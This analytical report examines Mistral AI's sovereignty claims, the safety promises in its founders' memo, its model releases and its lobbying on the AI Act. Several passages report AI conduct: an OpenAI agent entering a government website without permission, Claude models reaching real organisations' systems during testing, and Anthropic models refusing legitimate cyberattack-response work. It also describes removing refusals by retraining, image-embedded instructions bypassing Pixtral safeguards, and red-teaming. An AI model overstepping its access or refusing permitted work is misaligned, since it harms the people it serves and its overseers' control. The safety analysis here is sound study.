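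Microsoft also offers Mistral's models through its own products, including the assistant Copilot. A European company that uses them this way is again relying on an American provider. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American authorities can demand data that such a provider controls, even if it is stored in Europe. According to Telecompaper's *Microsoft cements AI infrastructure alliance with Mistral in multibillion-dollar deal*, Microsoft also lets customers run the models in "disconnected" environments. This should considerably reduce exposure to such demands.

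Mistral has gained the most independence in data centres. In 2023 the founders planned to rent 1,536 of Nvidia's H100 chips from large cloud companies. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 newer Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. It aims for 200 megawatts of capacity by 2027 and one gigawatt, about the output of a nuclear reactor, by 2030.

Customers can now use Large 4 on servers that Mistral says it will run "independently of other digital service providers and under European law". This commitment goes further than the regional service Mistral introduced in August, which lets customers choose processing in Europe or the United States but still allows limited transfers of data to subcontractors elsewhere. Mistral does business in America, which may give American courts some power over the company. But the new service doesn't rely on an American cloud provider that could be ordered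 to hand over customers' data or cut off their access.

Mistral still depends on American chips. It couldn't build a gigawatt of capacity without buying far more of them from Nvidia, and it has no European supplier of comparable chips. Europe does have some bargaining power, because ASML makes machines that chipmakers need. The chips Mistral has already installed would keep working if the US restricted exports, and using Nvidia chips doesn't give the US government access to the data on them.

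Whether this amounts to sovereignty depends on who should have control. If that is the customer, downloadable weights already provide most of the control needed. Stock is right that once weights are public, "it's impossible to cut off access". But this is also true of Chinese weights. In July 2026, the American company Hugging Face switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai when Anthropic's models refused much of the work of responding to a cyberattack.

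Stock argues against Chinese models because export controls might stop future ones and a developer could train a model to leak secrets. Export controls wouldn't affect weights that a customer already has. The fear of leaks is reasonable, but outsiders can't rule out the same risk in Mistral's models while the company keeps its training data secret. A European customer may still prefer a developer it can take to court, which is a good reason to choose Mistral.

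If sovereignty means a European supply chain, Mistral provides only part of it. Europe now has a company that can train a large model on its own premises, which it didn't have in 2023. But Mistral still needs American chips to train its next model, and it is counting on an American customer to help pay for the data centers that will house them.

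## What did the memo promise on safety, and how has Mistral acted on safety and regulation?

Mistral's founders say little about safety in their *strategic memo*. They argue that secret models can't be used for safety-critical work because they "cannot be inspected to guarantee their outputs to be safe". On the last page, they promise to release their own models "in a well-staged way" and to ensure that these "can only be used for purposes aligned with our values". Mistral would give a red team (testers who try to draw harmful behaviour from a model) early access so that it could correct the problems they found.

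The founders mention the "dangers" of AI without specifying them. They expected the safety promise to win the trust of public institutions, which they hoped would invest in the next round.

The two claims conflict. People who have everything they need to inspect a model also have everything they need to change it.

### What inspection can do

Having the weights does help. A hospital can test one fixed version for as long as it likes, knowing the developer won't suddenly replace it. Researchers can measure what happens inside the model while it answers, or retrain it to look for abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal.

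But none of this guarantees safe outputs. Nobody can work out from the weights how the model will respond to every prompt, and testing can only put an upper limit on the error rate. If the hospital tries 10,000 typical questions and gets no dangerous answers, it can be 95% confident that the true rate on such questions is below about 3 in 10,000. That allows up to about 300 dangerous answers in a million questions, and the limit doesn't apply to unusual questions or to users who try to trick the model.

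The founders were right that secrecy makes a model harder to check, but wrong to suggest that openness guarantees safety. Their claim that open models can be audited in critical industries is more defensible, although Mistral's secrecy about its training data limits such audits.

### Who controls how people use open weights?

Mistral can't keep its second promise for any model that the public can download, because it can't see what people do with their copies or take them back. A model's refusals come from training, so users can remove them with more training. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues did this to Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. Apache 2.0 doesn't forbid any harmful uses, and criminals would ignore a licence that did.

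Supporters of open weights reply, correctly, that public scrutiny finds faults. Mistral made this argument in September 2023, when it called open models "precious safeguards against the misuse of generative AI" because outsiders could audit them. But releasing a corrected model doesn't replace the copies people already have.

Another reply is that a model should be judged by the risk it adds to what is already available. This was a good argument for a small chat model in 2023, which mostly repeated material from the web. It is weaker for a model that can find and reproduce software flaws, though it still has some force for Large 4 because two Chinese open-weight models score higher on cybersecurity. But if every developer compares its model only with the last one released, the total risk can grow a great deal while each release seems to add little.

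The founders also planned to keep some control over the use of their strongest models by not publishing the weights. A company that supplies a model under contract knows who its customers are, and if it runs the model itself, it can cut off their access. Mistral could have supplied Large 4 this way, but it published the weights.

### Mistral 7B

Mistral's first release, in September 2023, did not follow the staged process in the memo. The company posted a torrent link, which let users share the model directly between their computers, so nobody could delete it afterwards. Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, then published 178 questions with the model's answers. Some answers explained how to commit violent crimes or described benefits of ethnic cleansing. The model refused other requests, with no clear pattern.

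Röttger's main objection, in 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot*, was that "safety was not evaluated or even mentioned in their public comms". He argued that Mistral had either not run safety tests or decided not to publish them, and that if it meant to release an unmoderated model, it should have been explicit about that from the start. He thought this was especially important because Mistral was well funded and was presenting its model as an alternative to Llama 2, which Meta had designed with safety in mind.

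Mistral didn't immediately reply to 404 Media, but it added a statement to its release page. It told users that the chat version "does not have any moderation mechanism" and that the company looked forward to working with the community on guardrails.

Mistral 7B probably added little danger, since much of this material was already online. 404 Media accepted that point but noted that a search engine responds to a question about killing one's wife with a domestic violence hotline, while Mistral's model suggested methods. About five months earlier, the founders had promised investors a staged release and a red team. The public saw neither, though Mistral may have tested the model privately. Mistral 7B is the clearest case of the company breaking the memo's safety promises.

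### The Pixtral tests

In May 2025 the American company Enkrypt AI published tests of two Mistral models that read images, Pixtral Large and Pixtral 12B. It used 500 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and found that instructions hidden in image files could get past the models' safeguards. Davies (2025) reported in *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation* that Enkrypt found the models 60 times as likely as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce material on the sexual exploitation of children, and 18 to 40 times as likely to give dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

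These ratios don't show how often the Pixtral models failed. No model can fail more than 100% of the time, so a ratio of 60 means the rivals failed on fewer than 2% of the prompts. At such low rates, a few more failures by a rival could have cut the ratio sharply. Enkrypt AI also had a commercial interest in alarming results, since the website that carries its *Multimodal Mistral Safety Report* (2025) advertises services for detecting and removing AI risks. That is a reason to repeat the tests, but it doesn't explain the answers Enkrypt obtained.

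Mistral told Davies that it had a "zero tolerance policy on child safety" and would examine the report in detail. It also said it was partnering with Thorn, a child-protection non-profit, on red-teaming for this problem. Thorn said it was not working with Mistral on red-teaming, though the two were in discussions. Mistral had signed up to Thorn's child-safety commitments the year before.

Developers can reduce such failures by adding a filter that checks a model's answers before users see them. MLCommons' *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)* rates a 2024 Mistral model with such a filter "Very Good" on a French-language safety benchmark. But people who run the weights themselves can leave the filter out.

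### The staged release of Large 4

By October 2026, Mistral's process was much closer to the one in the memo. It opened a moderated preview of Large 4 through its API on 6 October. Mistral said that, before publishing the weights, it was red-teaming the model with "cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners, and state authorities", who got a version with less moderation and expanded cyber capabilities. It published the weights 23 days after the preview opened.

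Mistral AI reports that the released model refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, up from about 95% for the preview, compared with 94% for Kimi K3, 87% for GLM-5.3 and 51% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These figures are averages over the cyber-related prompts in three test sets: JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, which contain harmful requests, and AgentHarm, which contains harmful tasks for agents (AI systems that act through software tools).

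The figure measures how the unaltered model responds to requests that test designers wrote to be harmful. The model still complies with about one in thirty, and a real attacker can rephrase a request or pose as a defender. An attacker posing as a defender is hard to detect because Mistral trained Large 4 to help security teams reproduce vulnerabilities, which is also useful for planning an attack. The figure also doesn't apply to copies retrained to stop refusing. The founders complained in 2023 that their rivals' output filters were easy to break, and that criticism applies at least as well to refusals in a downloadable model.

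Mistral warned that Large 4 could make attacks on other people's systems easier. According to Cornelißen, the company had observed this since the preview and planned to strengthen the safeguards over the coming months. People who run the model themselves will get the improvements only if they install a new version, which an attacker has no reason to do.

The preview therefore helped find problems, but Mistral published the weights before fully addressing one of them. Staging is most valuable before the weights come out, while the developer can still delay or cancel the release. Mistral could reasonably argue that defenders needed the model and that attackers already had Chinese models. That would justify the release, but by a different standard than allowing only uses that match the company's values.

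### Published safety policies

In May 2024 Mistral and 15 other organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), required each signatory to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The framework had to define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and explain how the company would stay below it. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

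Mistral missed the deadline. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an organisation that evaluates advanced models, still placed Mistral among the signatories without a framework. Twelve developers had published one by then. There is no clear sign that Mistral published one in 2026.

The commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, which may excuse Mistral, since its models have trailed those. But Cohere, Naver and G42 weren't leading the field either, and all three published frameworks. Mistral's founders also told investors that they would have the best technology within four years, so they could expect to need a framework.

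The company has since accepted a more formal set of duties. European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Mistral as a signatory of this voluntary code, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, names four risks that developers must always manage:

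- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the AI
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Developers must also write a safety framework and give the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. The framework must sort risks into measurable tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, according to a passage of the code quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

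Large 4 very probably falls under this chapter. The AI Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Mistral trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, each of which can in theory perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training. At 30% of that speed, the cluster would pass the threshold in about six weeks, and training a model of this size usually takes longer. Publishing the weights does not exempt the model. Mistral could still try to persuade the European Commission that Large 4 poses no systemic risk.

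If the chapter applies, Mistral must have a framework, but it may not have to publish more than a summary. The AI Office could therefore hold a full framework that the public has never seen. That might satisfy the code, but it would not satisfy the Seoul pledge to publish the framework.

### The memo and Italy's ChatGPT ban

The memo takes no position on AI legislation. The founders mention the law only as a problem for their competitors' customers, who might expose personal data to foreign jurisdictions or face a ban like Italy's. They write that secrecy about training data, and the uncontrollable outputs it can lead to, "formed the basis of ChatGPT ban in Italy".

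This is only partly right. Italy's data-protection authority did object to how OpenAI had collected its training data, but because OpenAI had no adequate legal basis for using people's personal data and hadn't informed them. It also objected to false statements about people and the lack of an age check, and it acted shortly after a leak of users' chats and payment details. OpenAI restored the service at the end of April 2023 after adding privacy notices, a way to object and an age check. It didn't have to publish its training data, so secrecy can't have been the decisive problem. An open-weight model trained on scraped personal data could have drawn much the same objection.

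### The campaign over the AI Act

Mistral's public views on regulation date from after the memo. On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a version of the AI Act with duties for developers of foundation models, the large general models that other companies build products on. Two weeks later more than 150 executives signed an open letter arguing that this version would damage Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. Cédric O helped organise the letter, and that autumn he warned that the law could kill Mistral.

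In November the French, German and Italian governments proposed codes of conduct for foundation models instead of binding duties. It is hard to say how much Mistral influenced this, since Germany's Aleph Alpha was also lobbying and the French and German governments both wanted national champions. Critics saw a conflict of interest in O's role because he had left the government only in 2022, owned shares in Mistral, and sat with Mensch on the French government's advisory committee on generative AI.

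Mensch argued publicly that the law should regulate products, not the underlying models. He compared a model to a programming language, which people can use to write good or bad software. On this view, a company that builds a medical chatbot should be responsible for the chatbot's safety, because the company knows the patients and what the chatbot is for. Mistral also feared that heavy legal obligations would favour large American companies, which could afford the lawyers.

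Critics replied that a small firm building a chatbot can't repair faults from a model's training, and that testing a model once at its source costs less than having thousands of customers test it separately. Regulating uses also does little about people who download a model to commit crimes, because they won't apply for approval. Mensch's argument works best for ordinary businesses with a known purpose. It also shifts responsibility away from Mistral, although the founders had promised in the memo that the company would make sure people used its models only for acceptable purposes.

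Legislators reached a compromise on the EU's AI Act in December 2023. Developers of all general-purpose models got some transparency duties, with exemptions for open-source models, and only developers of models with systemic risk had to meet the safety requirements. Mistral and its allies had softened the rules, but the law still covered general-purpose models.

On 3 July 2025 Mensch joined more than 40 other European business leaders in asking the EU to pause important parts of the AI Act for two years. They argued that the rules were unclear and overlapped, and companies needed time to prepare. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses. A week after the letter, Mistral announced that it would sign the Code of Practice. Signing is compatible with asking for a pause, because signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty while the law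 applies.

Mistral's 2026 playbook for European AI policy is more detailed and less confrontational. Mistral asks the EU to remove overlaps between the AI Act and laws such as the data-protection regulation, use common templates, and create one platform for reporting incidents. It also wants clearer thresholds for systemic risk and test environments in which regulators supervise developers of general-purpose models. It says the EU can do this "without sacrificing underlying regulatory goals".

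Most of these requests would cut duplicated work without weakening protection. The riskier request is that new rules apply only once the relevant standards and guidelines are ready. Companies need to know what compliance means, but industry helps write technical standards and often finishes them late. A fixed deadline after which the rules apply anyway would address this.

### Mensch on AI risk and slowing down

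Mensch has long been sceptical of warnings that AI could escape human control. In April 2024 he called the fascination with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work, "very religious". *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger* (Hogg, 2024) quotes him as saying, "I'm a strong atheist. So I don't believe in AGI". At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he dismissed the warnings of American AI chiefs as "mostly distraction tactics". He has also accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "fear marketing" and argued that the regulation they want would entrench monopolies, according to a franceinfo report relayed by PulseAugur's *Mistral AI CEO slams US rivals' fear marketing on AI regulation*.

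Mensch takes misuse more seriously. According to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*, he told a French commission of inquiry that modern models could orchestrate cyberattacks and suggest ways to exploit vulnerabilities. He added that Mistral's models could find the same flaws as Anthropic's Mythos. He was arguing that the French army shouldn't depend on an American model, but if he is right about Mistral's models, they need strong safeguards too.

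In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in developing the most powerful AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the call, but *Les patrons de l'IA veulent ralentir la course* (Loupia, 2026) pointed out that none of the three explained how to bring a slowdown about. Mensch did not join them. On 29 September he told CNBC that the American safety debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors", and Mistral had no plans to slow down. He expected its next model to close much of the gap with the American companies.

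He had some grounds for the charge of negligence. Constantin (2026), in *'A cover for the negligence'*, notes that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website without permission that month, and that Anthropic's Claude models had reached real organisations' systems in three cases during testing. But rivals' carelessness is as much a reason for stricter rules as for distrusting their motives. Mistral also has a commercial interest in opposing a slowdown that binds everyone, since it would make catching up harder.

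In October Mensch made a broader case for continuing, writing that Europe would be making "a fundamental mistake" if it left frontier models to the United States and China, and would have to accept whatever prices and conditions their owners set. Constantin (2026), in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*, reports that Mistral planned to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen put more weight on using frontier AI than on building it. The dispute is about economic dependence, and Mensch could be right about that even if the leading companies are moving too fast to be safe.

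His answer to the danger from agents is to contain them. He told CNBC that agents with many tools can do things nobody expects, and that Mistral gives its business customers systems to monitor them. This is sensible protection for a company that wants to control its agents, but it doesn't protect against someone who downloads Large 4 and runs it without the monitoring.
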